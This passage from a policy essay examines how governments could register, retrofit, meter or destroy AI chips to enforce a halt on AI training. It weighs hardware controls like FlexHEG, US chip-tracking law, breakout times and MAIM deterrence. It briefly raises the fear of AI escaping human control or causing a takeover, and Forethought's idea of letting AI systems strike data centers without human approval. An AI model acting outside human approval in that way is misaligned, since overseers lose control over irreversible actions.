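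Training across several servers, by contrast, requires each server to share its updates to the weights after every batch. For a model with 30 billion weights, small enough for each server to hold a full copy with its working data, those updates come to about 60 GB at two bytes per weight. The table shows how long it would take to send them once at different connection speeds, and how much waiting that would add over 100,000 batches, ignoring any overlap with other work.

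| Speed of link | Time per exchange | Total over 100,000 exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| 900 GB per second (NVLink inside a server) | 0.07 seconds | 1.9 hours |
| 25 gigabits per second | 19 seconds | 22 days |
| 1 gigabit per second | 8 minutes | 18 months |

MIRI's draft treats machines as one cluster if they are linked at more than 25 gigabits per second. Capping links at that speed would hinder a training run like this one but wouldn't prevent it. A limit meant to stop training would have to be much lower, perhaps a gigabit per second or less, and would still allow inference on any model that fits in one server.

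Developers can also have servers exchange updates less often during training, which shortens the waiting in proportion. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume the worst, that developers will be able to train large models across many sites with little loss of efficiency. If they can, slow links would add little protection. A slow link also doesn't report anything, and it works only until someone replaces it, so it too needs a sealed enclosure or regular visits.

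### Licenses and meters

The most ambitious controls would stop a chip from doing forbidden work. O’Gara and colleagues describe "offline licensing", in which a chip runs only if it holds a valid license, a short digital file that an authority has signed. The authority could issue licenses for a fixed period or for a fixed amount of computation. An owner who broke the rules wouldn't get another, and the chip would stop working when its current license ran out.

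Enforcing a license for a fixed amount of computation requires measuring how much a chip has done. The H100 already has counters that record how many operations it performs and how much data it exchanges with other chips. Ansari considers adapting these counters the cheapest approach, because the circuits already exist, but also the weakest against a determined owner. Nvidia designed the counters to find faults, not to resist tampering.

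A sturdier meter would have to be built into new chips, because nobody can add transistors to a finished one. James Petrie, a researcher on hardware controls, has proposed scattering thousands of small security blocks across a chip, each of which would cut off essential functions once the licensed computation ran out. According to Ansari, each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would therefore need fewer than 400 million, or less than half a percent of the H100's 80 billion, so they would take up very little space.

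### FlexHEG

Petrie also led work on the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), the best-developed design for a control that sits around the chip. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) propose in *Interim Report* to put each AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, secure processor. Everything going to or from the AI chip would pass through the secure processor, which could inspect, encrypt or block it.

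The secure processor could enforce whatever rules the parties agreed on, such as a limit on the total FLOP in a training run or on the number of chips that may work together. Changing the rules would take signatures from a minimum number of authorized parties, say five governments out of seven, so no government could change them alone. Anyone could check the code, and the processor would send nothing out without the owner's knowledge. These measures are meant to let American owners trust that China isn't spying through the device, and Chinese owners trust that the United States isn't.

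To stop owners from ignoring updates, the secure processor would require a new signed update at regular intervals, perhaps every three months, and block the chip if none arrived. Because this could allow authorities to impose ever harsher rules, Petrie and colleagues suggest that owners could always return to a permanently approved minimum set of rules, such as a limit on cluster size. If someone opened the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and blow microscopic fuses on the AI chip, disabling it for good.

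Some of the control hardware could be added around existing chips, because the secure processor is a separate component. Petrie and colleagues were already building a demonstration version from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit, including the AI chip, though they didn't intend it to meet all their security requirements.

The rest depends on new hardware. The fuses that destroy the chip have to be on the chip itself, so an enclosure around an H100 could record that someone had opened it and erase its own keys, but it couldn't destroy the chip as the design intends. Bringing the chip's memory and all its connections inside the secure boundary would probably mean replacing the circuit board as well. Ansari notes that no published work has measured how much performance is lost when a second processor handles all of the chip's traffic. For chips already sold, FlexHEG is therefore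 a stronger network tap in a sealed box. That may be worth having, but it lacks the automatic shut-off that makes the full design attractive for a halt.

### How long retrofits would take

The most often cited estimate comes from a 2024 report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They estimated that controls able to withstand serious attack would take two to five years to develop. Ansari cites the same report for 18 months to four years of development, followed by four more years before enough chips have the controls. The development ranges roughly agree, but the first doesn't include deployment time.

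| Estimate from | What it covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Aarne, Fist and Withers (CNAS) | Robust controls | 2 to 5 years |
| Ansari, citing the CNAS report | Development, then wide deployment | 18 months to 4 years, then 4 years |
| Petrie and colleagues | Research and development for FlexHEG | Several years |
| Harack and colleagues | Checking rules on data-center computation | Within 5 years of serious effort |
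| MIRI | Retrofits, if the chips are already tracked | 1 to 2 years |
| Alexander, on Plan A | Monitoring equipment for inspected data centers | 1 to 2 years |

The shorter estimates are mostly for equipment around the chip, and they assume that governments treat the work as urgent. MIRI's estimate also assumes that the hardest part, finding the chips, is already done. The longer estimates include the time needed to design a chip, manufacture it and wait for it to come into wide use.

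These figures are best read as informed guesses, because none comes from building a working system and timing it. They also aren't independent, since Aarne worked on the CNAS report, FlexHEG and the Oxford report, and MIRI's Scher co-wrote the Oxford report. Still, nobody in the group thinks strong controls could be ready on the day a halt begins. Baker and colleagues expect operators will probably be able to get around both built-in and attached technical measures until research has advanced substantially.

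The rapid growth of computing power is a strong argument for starting early. If every new AI chip had good controls from today and the world's total computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year, chips without controls would make up 40% of the total after one year and 16% after two. The number of chips without controls wouldn't fall, but a halt that began two years from now would require retrofitting only today's chips, instead of more than six times as much computing power.

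### The Chip Security Act

By the end of 2026, the United States was close to requiring the mildest of these controls, though to stop chip smuggling to China rather than to enforce a halt. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. A House committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to *Chip Security Act* (2025) on the bill tracker FastDemocracy. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that by November the Senate had put it into its version of the annual defense bill.

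Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the bill needed, approved it on December 3. Eastland reported in Bloomberg's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had cleared the bill for the final defense package with minimal changes. For the bill to become law, Congress still had to pass the package, as it has done every year for half a century.

The act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking advanced AI chips sent abroad. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, it covers two export-control categories, 3A090 and 4A090, which include high-performance AI chips and the computers that contain them. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the March text, which applies to chips exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country and gives the department a year to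 impose the requirement.

As worded, the act would not cover most of the chips that a halt has to deal with. It would not apply to a chip that is already in an American data center and stays there, and it would apply to one already installed in Malaysia only if somebody moved it or passed it on.

The requirement has also become looser. A version posted in August 2025 (House Rules Committee, 2025) required a mechanism "that permits location verification". The March 2026 text accepts periodic audits at the customer's site as one of several alternatives. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, reasonably objects that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced, so owners may have time to prepare. The June 2026 text, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, begins by ordering a study of which mechanisms might work.

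The act's supporters have also ruled out the strongest controls. According to the bill's text, as quoted by the CAIS Action Fund, nobody may read it as requiring a kill switch or a geofence, which would disable a chip outside a permitted area. A chip moved to a forbidden country would therefore keep working. This helped to answer Nvidia's objections, but it shows how far American politics was from accepting anything like FlexHEG.

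### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia's public position on tracking changed during the same period. Its trade body, the Semiconductor Industry Association, called the act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia staff told him privately that tracking was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports his account, which is based on conversations and hasn't been confirmed by Nvidia.

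Nvidia's software suggests he was right, at least about rough location. *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (Reuters, December 2025) reported that Nvidia had built an optional update that could show which country a chip was in. The company announced its opt-in monitoring service that month and made it generally available in 2026 as Fleet Intelligence. A small program that customers install on their servers sends readings to Nvidia but can't change anything on the machine.

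On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would make the tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that Nvidia would also continue to check chips in person at customers' sites. Nvidia didn't say when the requirement would start, which chips it would cover or what would happen to a company that refused.

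By Nvidia's count, Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 chips at the time, or about half a percent of what the leading designers had shipped by late 2025. That number could rise quickly if the new rule takes effect, but Fleet Intelligence will still not cover chips from Google, Amazon or Huawei.

### What happened to Nvidia's mining limiter

Gaming cards would be harder to retrofit with controls. In February 2021, Nvidia launched the RTX 3060 with a limiter that roughly halved its speed at mining Ethereum, a cryptocurrency, so that miners would leave more cards for gamers. The limiter failed within about three weeks. Nvidia added revised limiters to other cards from May 2021, but by May 2022 those had failed on most models.

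Nvidia had about the best possible conditions for restricting consumer hardware. It built the limiter in before it sold the cards, controlled the official software that ran them, and had to recognize only one well-known type of calculation. AI training is more varied and harder to distinguish from permitted work. A retrofit would also need the consent of millions of people who already own unrestricted cards.

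The comparison is somewhat unfair to retrofitting. Miners had an immediate financial reason to remove the limit, they broke no law by doing so, and Nvidia was protecting its customers' access to graphics cards rather than international security. A government could invest more and threaten penalties. But one person who defeats a software limit can share the method with everyone else, and penalties only deter owners who think the authorities might find them. Controls of this kind would work better in future gaming cards than in the ones people already have.

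### Owners who refuse

Data-center owners can refuse too, by declining to install an update or by keeping their machines offline so that no landmark gets a reply. Critics conclude that retrofits reach only chips that the authorities have already found.

Inspectors can deal with refusal when chips are registered. If a chip in a declared facility stops responding, they know its address and can visit. Some legitimate sites stay offline for security, but they can be audited in person, as the Chip Security Act would allow. Petrie and colleagues think a FlexHEG chip could work even in a building with no outside connection, and its owner couldn't put off updates indefinitely because the chip would stop working. Ordinary chips would keep running without the update, however, so someone would first have to fit them with the device that prevents refusal.

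Suppliers have some influence as well. A seller of AI servers in Malaysia told Martin that his company would adopt Nvidia's tool if doing so helped its customers get approval for chips. This influence depends on owners wanting newer hardware. If a halt stopped production, Nvidia would have no new chips to withhold and would lose much of its influence over owners of existing ones. Governments would have to use their own powers instead, such as closing facilities that don't comply, which again requires knowing where the facilities are.

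The critics are right about unregistered chips, because even the best retrofit would leave them without controls. Retrofitting can replace some of the moving and inspecting in MIRI's plan, but the search for unregistered chips would still be necessary.

Location software can make the search for chips easier if it is installed before a halt begins. A chip that has reported its location since it was installed doesn't need to be found when the halt starts, and if thousands of chips suddenly stopped reporting beforehand, that would be a warning. This is the best reason for people who want a halt to support location software now, despite its 20-mile margin of error and limited coverage.

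A government that wants to cheat is harder to stop, because it can shield its own operators from inspection and assign its best engineers to defeat the controls. Ansari argues that a device does not have to be unbreakable to be useful against a state, but it should leave evidence of tampering, which is the standard the IAEA applies to its seals. That is more realistic than making a chip no state can break into, but inspectors still have to get into the building to check for the evidence.

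## The case for destroying or decommissioning the chips

Registration and retrofitting leave working chips in a country whose government might later abandon the halt. If its soldiers took over a declared data center, foreign inspectors could report it but couldn't stop it. The government would have the chips, the electricity, the cooling and probably the staff, and could begin a banned training run within days. People who want the chips destroyed don't want a halt lasting decades to depend on every future government in Washington and Beijing supporting it.

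Moving chips into fewer buildings might even make it easier for the host government to seize them, because it would no longer have to take them from hundreds of owners. Scher and colleagues, however, see consolidation as a safeguard, because other countries can watch and disable a few large sites more easily than many small ones.

Under MIRI's draft treaty, a country that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and, in that time, hand over its covered clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. A government planning to train a dangerous system would presumably ignore these rules. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the precedent of North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons program despite sanctions.

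### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long a party that abandons a halt needs to train a dangerous system. It depends mainly on how many chips the party has and how much computation the training takes. Nobody knows how much computation a dangerous system would take. The table below assumes 10²⁷ FLOP, which is 50 times what outsiders estimate GPT-4 took, at 16-bit precision and 40% utilization.

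| H100-equivalents available | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|
| 5 million (a third of the world's total in January 2026) | 6 days |
| 1 million | 29 days |
| 100,000 | 10 months |
| 10,000 | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 80 years |

These are minimum times, because a developer would also need test runs and would find it hard to reach 40% utilization with five million chips spread over many sites.

Scher and colleagues think that if governments decommissioned both the chips and the supply chain, rebuilding might take a decade or more, so other countries would have years to notice the new factories and respond. If a government seized a million working chips instead, other countries would have about a month before it finished a training run. The draft treaty gives a country accused of a violation 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. With five million chips, the run would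 be nearly finished by the time the explanation was due.

Destroying the chips would gain a decade only if the factories were closed too. Based on Epoch AI's trend, factories running at the past year's pace could replace the entire stock in about 20 months, so destroying only the chips would gain less than two years.

The case for destruction also depends on finding nearly all the chips. A government that kept about 8,000 H100s could complete a 10²⁷ FLOP training run in ten years, the time it would take to rebuild the chip industry, if the chips lasted that long. Those 8,000 would be roughly one in 2,000 of the world's H100-equivalents in January 2026, and no search is likely to be that thorough. Incomplete destruction would still slow training. A government left with 50,000 chips instead of a million would need 19 months for the same run instead of one.

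### Dismantling the chips and the factories together

In *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* (2026), the AI researcher David Krueger proposes that governments get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. He thinks this is easier than it sounds, because the most important factories and their suppliers are in the United States or allied countries, and data centers are hard to hide. Governments would buy out the companies and pay anyone who handed in an unaccounted-for chip, "perhaps with a big mark-up". They might also have to monitor people who had worked in the industry, in case some started again in secret.

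Krueger argues for destroying the chips partly to protect civil liberties. He expects that if dangerous AI becomes cheaper to build every year, governments that leave the hardware in circulation will drift toward mass surveillance. He also fears they will bomb data centers in a panic if a disaster surprises them. If the chips were destroyed, governments could watch former chip engineers instead, which would intrude on far fewer people than watching everyone with a computer.

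This is a good reason to prefer removal to permanent monitoring, but governments would still have to find the same chips as under a registry. Owners would also have more reason to hide their chips if they expected to lose them. Krueger concedes that the effort is bound to miss some hardware. He also thinks that removal becomes less effective the longer governments wait, because chips and chipmaking knowledge spread over time.

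The idea also came up in discussion of *AI 2040*, a scenario that recommends slowing AI development (Plan A). It includes a shorter alternative scenario, Plan S, in which governments shut down AI development for decades. A member of the AI Futures Project wrote that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A". The group's main worry is that the shutdown deal would probably collapse eventually and the race would resume.

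A reader suggested that governments make the race harder to resume by destroying much of the existing stock of chips, the advanced factories, the lithography machines and the equipment used to build those machines, and by dispersing the teams with the relevant expertise. One of the scenario's authors replied that this was plausibly as good as Plan A or better, but that hidden chips might be more dangerous then.

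He gave the example of a covert project with 100,000 GPUs. It would be too small to matter much under Plan A, but it could be the most powerful AI project anywhere in a world that had destroyed its chips. He imagined talks about safely restarting AI development dragging on into 2040, while the covert researchers made their algorithms ten or a hundred times more efficient and came within a few years of automating AI research.

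Part of this objection applies to any halt, because no legal project would be pulling ahead of the covert one whether or not the declared chips still existed. But governments with working chips could respond by starting their own project. Governments that had destroyed theirs would have to find the covert project and stop it, and a state could make that harder by dividing its covert chips among several buildings.

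### Destruction certificates

Even under a treaty that leaves most chips intact, owners will need to dispose of broken and surplus ones. If they only had to report chips as scrapped, they could file false reports and keep the chips. MIRI's draft therefore forbids owners to destroy chips without supervision. They must use a method that the treaty's technical body has approved and submit a certificate of destruction. Nobody may salvage or resell parts without permission. Scher and colleagues also suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price, so that nobody repairs them for use at an unmonitored site.

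Arms control offers some precedents. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 listed by name the warships that the United States and other naval powers had to scrap. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, countries have declared 97 production facilities and verifiably destroyed most of them.

Chips are much smaller than battleships, and there are millions of them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) lists verifying the decommissioning of obsolete AI chips among its "wicked problems", which purely technical fixes cannot solve. A certificate can show that a particular chip no longer works, but inspectors still need a complete registry to confirm that the owner had no others.

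### Why MIRI would keep most of the chips

Scher and colleagues considered destroying all existing chips and decided against it. Their main reason is that people already use AI services that run on this hardware, and a halt on training doesn't require switching those services off. They also want countries to gain something by joining the treaty. Members can buy and use AI chips under supervision, while non-members can't buy them. If joining meant giving up AI chips altogether, reluctant countries would have less reason to sign.

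They accept that keeping the chips shortens breakout time, and say their compromise may not strike the best balance. The draft would help a little by letting the Executive Council cap chip production at a level that replaces aging chips and allows modest growth, so that no country builds up a large surplus. It would also require operators to switch off chips that inspectors can't verify, but this lengthens breakout time less than destroying them would, because a government could seize the idle chips and turn them back on.

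Scher and colleagues are optimistic because they expect other countries to act in time against a government that broke out of the agreement. The draft authorizes "protective actions" as a last resort, including cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. In an emergency, a country could take these actions without first trying sanctions.

### Threatening destruction instead

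Some proposals would keep the chips but let each side disable the other's. Scher and colleagues mention kill switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's clusters, but their draft does not include these switches. They also suggest putting important data centers in third countries, where other governments could confiscate or destroy them if the owner withdrew.

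Plan A combines these ideas under the name Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how it would work. Nearly all American data centers would be in Mongolia, and their chips would need regular encrypted messages from China to keep running. China's data centers would be in Canada and would need messages from the United States. If either country caught the other breaking the deal, it would stop sending the messages and destroy the other's data centers.

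Hendrycks and his co-authors think a looser version already exists without a treaty. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that sees a rival trying to dominate through AI sabotages the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and escalating to strikes on data centers if necessary. They recommend that states make their escalation plans clear and build data centers far from cities. *To MAIM or not to MAIM*, an essay on nuclear deterrence and AI, calls this deterrence unrealistic and warns that the AI race gives states more reason to strike first.

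Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known call for force in a 2023 essay for *Time* magazine. He wanted governments to shut down all large GPU clusters and large training runs under a worldwide ban, and to be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. Krueger recalls that people considered this a fringe view at the time. Two years later, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, co-wrote the proposal for MAIM. But Yudkowsky recommended force to uphold a ban on everyone, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to threaten it for their own security while continuing to develop AI.

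### Would a government carry out the threat?

A threat to destroy data centers deters a government only if that government believes the other side would carry it out. Forethought doubts that China or the United States could always detect a violation and respond within days, which might be all the time they had under Plan A. Forethought doubts even more that they would choose to respond.

If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy the American data centers, but the United States would then destroy China's, and both would lose nearly all their computing power. Or China could abandon the deal too and race, and both would keep their data centers. The first option would immediately harm Chinese companies and citizens. It also wouldn't make the two countries equal again, because the United States would already be ahead and could copy its models and research elsewhere before it lost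 the data centers.

China might even end up further behind. Under Plan A, each country keeps some chips in cold storage, out of its rival's reach, in proportion to what it had before the deal. In 2040, China would have 20% of the world's computing power and the United States 35%, but China would have 8% of the chips in cold storage and the United States 80%. Mutual destruction would leave only the stored chips, so China would fall from more than half of American computing power to a tenth of it.

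Fear of retaliation deters countries from launching a nuclear attack, but under a halt on AI training it would discourage them from punishing a violation. Forethought concludes that the threat of punishment stays credible only while both governments remain strongly convinced that racing to superintelligence risks an AI takeover. Presidents change, and public support for a pause may fade.

Carrying out the threat would also become more destructive as Plan A proceeds. By the later years, robots could quickly build new chip factories and data centers, so each side would have to destroy the other's factories and robots too, and with them most of the physical economy. Forethought points out that Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against export controls on its chips. Pressure against destroying most of the economy would be far greater.

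The argument is convincing against Plan A but weaker against a halt. Forethought estimates that computing power under Plan A grows about 100-fold from 2030 to 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, so there is more to lose each year and less time to react. Under a halt that also limited chip production, there would be no robot economy to destroy, and other countries might have weeks or months of warning. A country could also begin by withholding the messages that keep its rival's chips running. That would cost less than bombing and could be reversed, although Forethought notes that a cheating country might have secretly disabled the shut-off beforehand. Even so, a government that has just caught its rival cheating has good reason to keep its own chips.

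Forethought suggests, as a possible fix, letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centers of a country that breaks the deal, without human approval. This would make the threat of bombing more credible, but a false alarm could lead the systems to destroy the data centers before anyone could intervene.

If the chips are destroyed at the start of a halt, no government has to make that decision in a crisis. But governments would have to give up valuable hardware while everyone is still cooperating. Forethought expects people to be very reluctant to do that, and leans toward pausing the growth of computing power first and letting software advance slowly. For a halt, too, stopping chip production early would be easier than destroying chips later.

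### What removal would cost

A rough estimate of the chips' cost is $450 billion, based on a price of $30,000 for each of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that existed in January 2026. That price is too high for older chips, and newer ones cost less for the same computing power, but the stock has also grown since then.

Estimating the cost of buying all the chips from data center spending gives a similar order of magnitude. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that more than $500 billion has gone into new American AI data centers. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, put one year's spending at about $670 billion for the largest American technology companies and almost $1 trillion worldwide. These figures include buildings and power equipment as well as chips. Buying all the chips would therefore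 probably cost between $500 billion and $1 trillion, no more than the world is spending on data centers in a year.

Owners would say they were losing more than that. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million, or over 5% of its value, which implies that the site is worth around $10 billion. Such a site could run about 70,000 H100s if its servers and cooling used as much power as the chips. Those chips would cost $2.1 billion, about a fifth of the site's value. If the same ratio held everywhere, the owners of 15 million H100-equivalents could claim losses of around $2 trillion.

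American law would probably entitle chip owners to the market value of their chips rather than the profit they hoped to make. Courts usually interpret "just compensation" in the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause this way, and the Supreme Court confirmed in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) that the clause protects movable goods, in that case raisins, as well as land. The parties would still have to agree on a price, since a halt would lower the market value of AI chips and owners would want the price from before the announcement.

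The government might also argue that it owed the owners nothing because the chips were a public danger. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Supreme Court let Virginia cut down cedar trees carrying a disease that threatened apple orchards, without paying the owners for the trees. That argument would be harder to make for chips running a hospital's software, and harder still if the government kept similar chips for itself.

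The mark-up Krueger suggests for unaccounted-for chips would cost little by comparison. If a search missed 1.5% of the January 2026 total, buying those 225,000 chips at double the usual price would cost $13.5 billion. The scheme could begin only after sales of new chips had stopped. Otherwise, people could buy chips for $30,000 and sell them to the government for $60,000. It also wouldn't persuade a state to give up chips it was hiding for a secret project.

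Compensation would go to the owners, while people who use AI would lose chatbots, coding assistants and other services that a halt on training could have left running. Closing the factories would also affect other products. Scher and colleagues note that some of the same manufacturing processes make smartphone chips. Krueger answers that phones and laptops haven't improved much recently, so consumers would give up little besides AI. He may be right if older factories could supply enough chips for phones and laptops, but his plan would need to ensure that supply before the advanced factories closed.

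Governments could avoid much of the expense by closing the factories and letting the existing chips wear out. Today's AI services could continue for a while, and nobody would have to buy out the data centers. But breakout time would stay short until most of the chips had failed.

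## The case that the stock cannot be policed at an acceptable cost

Registering, retrofitting and destroying chips all require governments to decide which chips to control, find them, and keep checking on their owners. Skeptics think governments can't do this without intruding on almost everyone who uses a computer. Some add that the power governments would gain could be as dangerous as the AI they were trying to prevent.

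Some of these skeptics take the risks of AI seriously. One essay against "draconian" control of computing power comes from a specialist in AI workloads who says he played a leading role in advising the US government on chip export controls. He thinks AI could escape human control, and he supports some export controls and customer checks. But he argues that people who want to slow AI by controlling the world's chips ignore the chance that whoever runs the controls could set up a permanent dictatorship.

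Other critics were responding to Plan A, which would let AI progress continue under a rising ceiling. Many of their objections apply at least as strongly to a halt, which needs the same search for chips and can tolerate fewer missed chips.

### Why chips are harder to control than uranium

The former adviser thinks AI chips are a poor match for uranium, which supporters of chip controls often cite because governments have tracked it for decades. In large quantities, uranium has two main uses, bombs and electricity. Inspectors can follow the fuel to the power station and stop there, because nobody needs to know what people do with the electricity. Tracking an AI chip to its owner is not enough, because the same chip can train a language model or simulate a protein, and somebody has to look at the owner's work to find out which.

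One expert spent months looking for a technical method that would block only the excessively risky uses and keep nearly all the others private. He concluded that there probably wasn't one, and he knows of no real precedent in the history of computing. His failed search doesn't prove that no such method exists, but it is consistent with the unfinished state of research on retrofits.

But a halt requires less than he was looking for. Inspectors only have to distinguish large training runs from other computing, which is easier than distinguishing dangerous computing from harmless computing. Someone with a handful of chips can't complete a large run quickly, so inspectors can ignore them without knowing what they are computing. MIRI's exemption for 16 or fewer H100-equivalents relies on this.

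Even in a large data center, chips that are running a chatbot today could be training a model tomorrow, so inspectors would have to see something of what customers were doing. Under MIRI's draft, a university that now runs its own servers would have to move its computing to such a data center. This consolidation would make inspection easier partly by letting inspectors see more people's work.

### What counts as an AI chip?

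Governments can't register AI chips without defining them, and critics doubt that any definition would work. One reader of Astral Codex Ten called AI chips "somewhat optimized versions of things billions of consumers already own". Graphics and AI both consist largely of multiplying and adding long lists of numbers, so lawmakers would have to define AI chips by how fast or specialized they are. Another reader predicted that manufacturers would immediately design chips to do as much useful work as possible while falling just outside the rules.

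Since October 2023, US export controls have scored each chip by its total processing performance, which is its speed in trillions of operations per second, without sparsity, multiplied by the number of bits in each number. Gaming cards that score below 4,800 are exempt.

Nvidia's advertised speed for the RTX 5090 is 3,352 trillion 4-bit operations per second with sparsity, so its score is:

3,352 ÷ 2 × 4 = 6,704

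The H100 scores 15,832 by the same method. Nvidia made a version of the gaming card for Chinese customers, the RTX 5090 D, with an advertised speed of 2,375 trillion operations per second. It scores 4,750, which is 1% below the limit.

US export rules also separate chips by purpose. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) explains in *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* that high-end consumer cards in principle need a license for export to China but qualify for a special exception, at the export agency's discretion, because they are not "designed or marketed for use in data centers". This division comes from the rules in place before January 2026, when the Commerce Department changed its licensing policy for some chips sold to China.

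A test based on marketing is flawed because how a card is marketed doesn't affect what it can compute. IAPS finds that Chinese companies are probably already using American gaming cards for small and medium-sized AI jobs. It still advises the export agency to keep the marketing distinction for now, because it is very hard to write a precise technical definition that chip designers can't get around. It knows of no proposed definition that is good enough.

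Under the proposal, a technical definition would ideally replace the current one eventually. Until then, the agency would refuse the exception for blacklisted buyers and for any future gaming card highly suitable for large AI jobs. The proposal also calls for manufacturers to make their consumer cards more distinct from their data-center chips.

This is sensible advice for export control, which decides whether to allow a sale. It is less useful for a halt, which has to deal with cards people already own. If someone fills a warehouse with a thousand gaming cards, how Nvidia marketed them no longer matters.

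MIRI's draft mostly leaves the definition to the treaty's technical body, but suggests physical markers such as high-bandwidth memory. These stacks of memory chips, mounted beside the processor, supply data faster than ordinary memory. The H100 has them and the RTX 5090 doesn't. An inspector can check for them by looking at the chip, so they are a more reliable marker than a marketing claim.

A rule that used only high-bandwidth memory to tell AI chips from gaming GPUs would misclassify some products. Nvidia's L40S, a data-center card for AI, uses ordinary graphics memory, while AMD's Radeon VII, a gaming card from 2019, has high-bandwidth memory. The rule would also give manufacturers a reason to build AI chips without that memory.

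MIRI doesn't claim that all consumer hardware would be exempt. In an online discussion, a contributor to the draft noted that Nvidia sells desktop GPUs for AI that are often within a factor of three of its data-center chips, and expected these to count as AI chips. The contributor thought the gap between the H100 and the best consumer cards was probably less than tenfold, and that having to ban the top gaming cards would be "not so bad", but that banning laptops would be very costly or impossible. MIRI also thinks that monitoring ordinary computers would be wrong, and perhaps unworkable.

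The draft would not make a card illegal just because it is classed as an AI chip. The draft's main duties begin above 16 H100-equivalents, and even by the stricter 8-bit measure it takes 38 RTX 5090s to reach that limit. Someone with one or two cards for games would have nothing to declare. Critics reply that the limit may be lowered.

### Would the rules spread to personal computers?

Any definition of an AI chip would be somewhat arbitrary, but one Astral Codex Ten reader argued that arbitrary lines are common in law. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, objects to apple butter that averages four or more rodent hairs per 100 grams, but allows three. Another reader replied that nobody pays extra for rodent hair, whereas chipmakers would profit from getting as close to the limit as possible. The RTX 5090 D suggests that the second reader is right about the incentive.

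The same reply described how the rules might spread. Once governments controlled AI chips, the best chip just outside the definition would become the cheapest way to train AI, so regulators would have to control that chip too. To avoid extending the rule every year, they would write a much broader one, and eventually it would cover almost anything that can run a program.

Regulators could leave a safety margin by setting the limit low enough that a chip just under it would be too weak to matter. But the wider the margin, the more ordinary hardware the rule would cover.

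MIRI's draft avoids part of this problem because it limits the total computing power in a cluster. A chip that is 10% slower counts 10% less toward the limit, so a manufacturer gains nothing by making a chip slightly slower. But a chip that falls outside the definition of an AI chip doesn't count toward the limit at all, so manufacturers still have an incentive to design chips that fall outside it.

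Some owners worry that home computers will reach the limit even if it stays the same. One Astral Codex Ten reader built a desktop computer from old server parts because they were much cheaper than new parts with the same performance. He would accept controls only on hardware that needs more electricity than a normal 120-volt outlet can supply.

MIRI's limit meets that condition today. A standard American outlet supplies up to 1,800 watts, enough for two H100s. A cluster at the limit, with sixteen H100s, draws 11,200 watts, not counting the rest of the servers. If future chips did a little over six times as much work per watt as the H100, one outlet could power a cluster at the limit. That could well happen under Plan A, where chips keep improving, but a halt that also froze chip production could prevent it.

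The limit might also come down. On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that "something would be lost" if individuals couldn't own more than about eight unmonitored H100s. They accept that loss because they would rather hamper a few people's projects with too low a limit than risk killing everyone with one that is too high. Nine H100s would cost at least $270,000, so for now the limit would affect very few individuals.

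That reasoning gives no clear point at which to stop lowering the limit. If the risk is human extinction, a limit of four chips looks better than eight, and two looks better than four. The website also warns that researchers could study existing models and invent algorithms that do more with less hardware, so it calls for a ban on such research. If the ban failed, governments would have to choose between keeping a limit that no longer worked and lowering it enough to cover chips in people's homes.

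### The power that governments would gain

The former export-control adviser worries most about what governments would do with the system. Whoever controlled the world's computing power would control something that every industry needs. He thinks creating that power is especially risky while democracies are weakening, because a leader could use it to rule permanently. He thinks this could be worse than human extinction, since it could involve immense suffering.

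Séb Krier, an AI policy specialist who used to work for the British government, makes a similar criticism of Plan A. He argues that states have been responsible for the worst abuses far more often than businesses have. He thinks Plan A's monitoring is designed to catch countries that break the deal and does little to stop governments from abusing the monitoring.

*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* says that the US government can already see what goes on in data centers if it wants to. The president can use emergency production powers to take control of an AI company, or export controls to block its products. It argues that monitoring equipment which also informs the public and foreign governments would spread that power more widely.

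In this reply, the planners underrate the difference between being able to obtain information and receiving it continuously. Today, officials usually need a reason to get a company's records, and the company may fight them in court. Once network taps are in place, a later government could quietly extend their use. Still, the planners are right that people would be under surveillance even if the chips were left alone, especially if a few AI companies ended up with most of the power.

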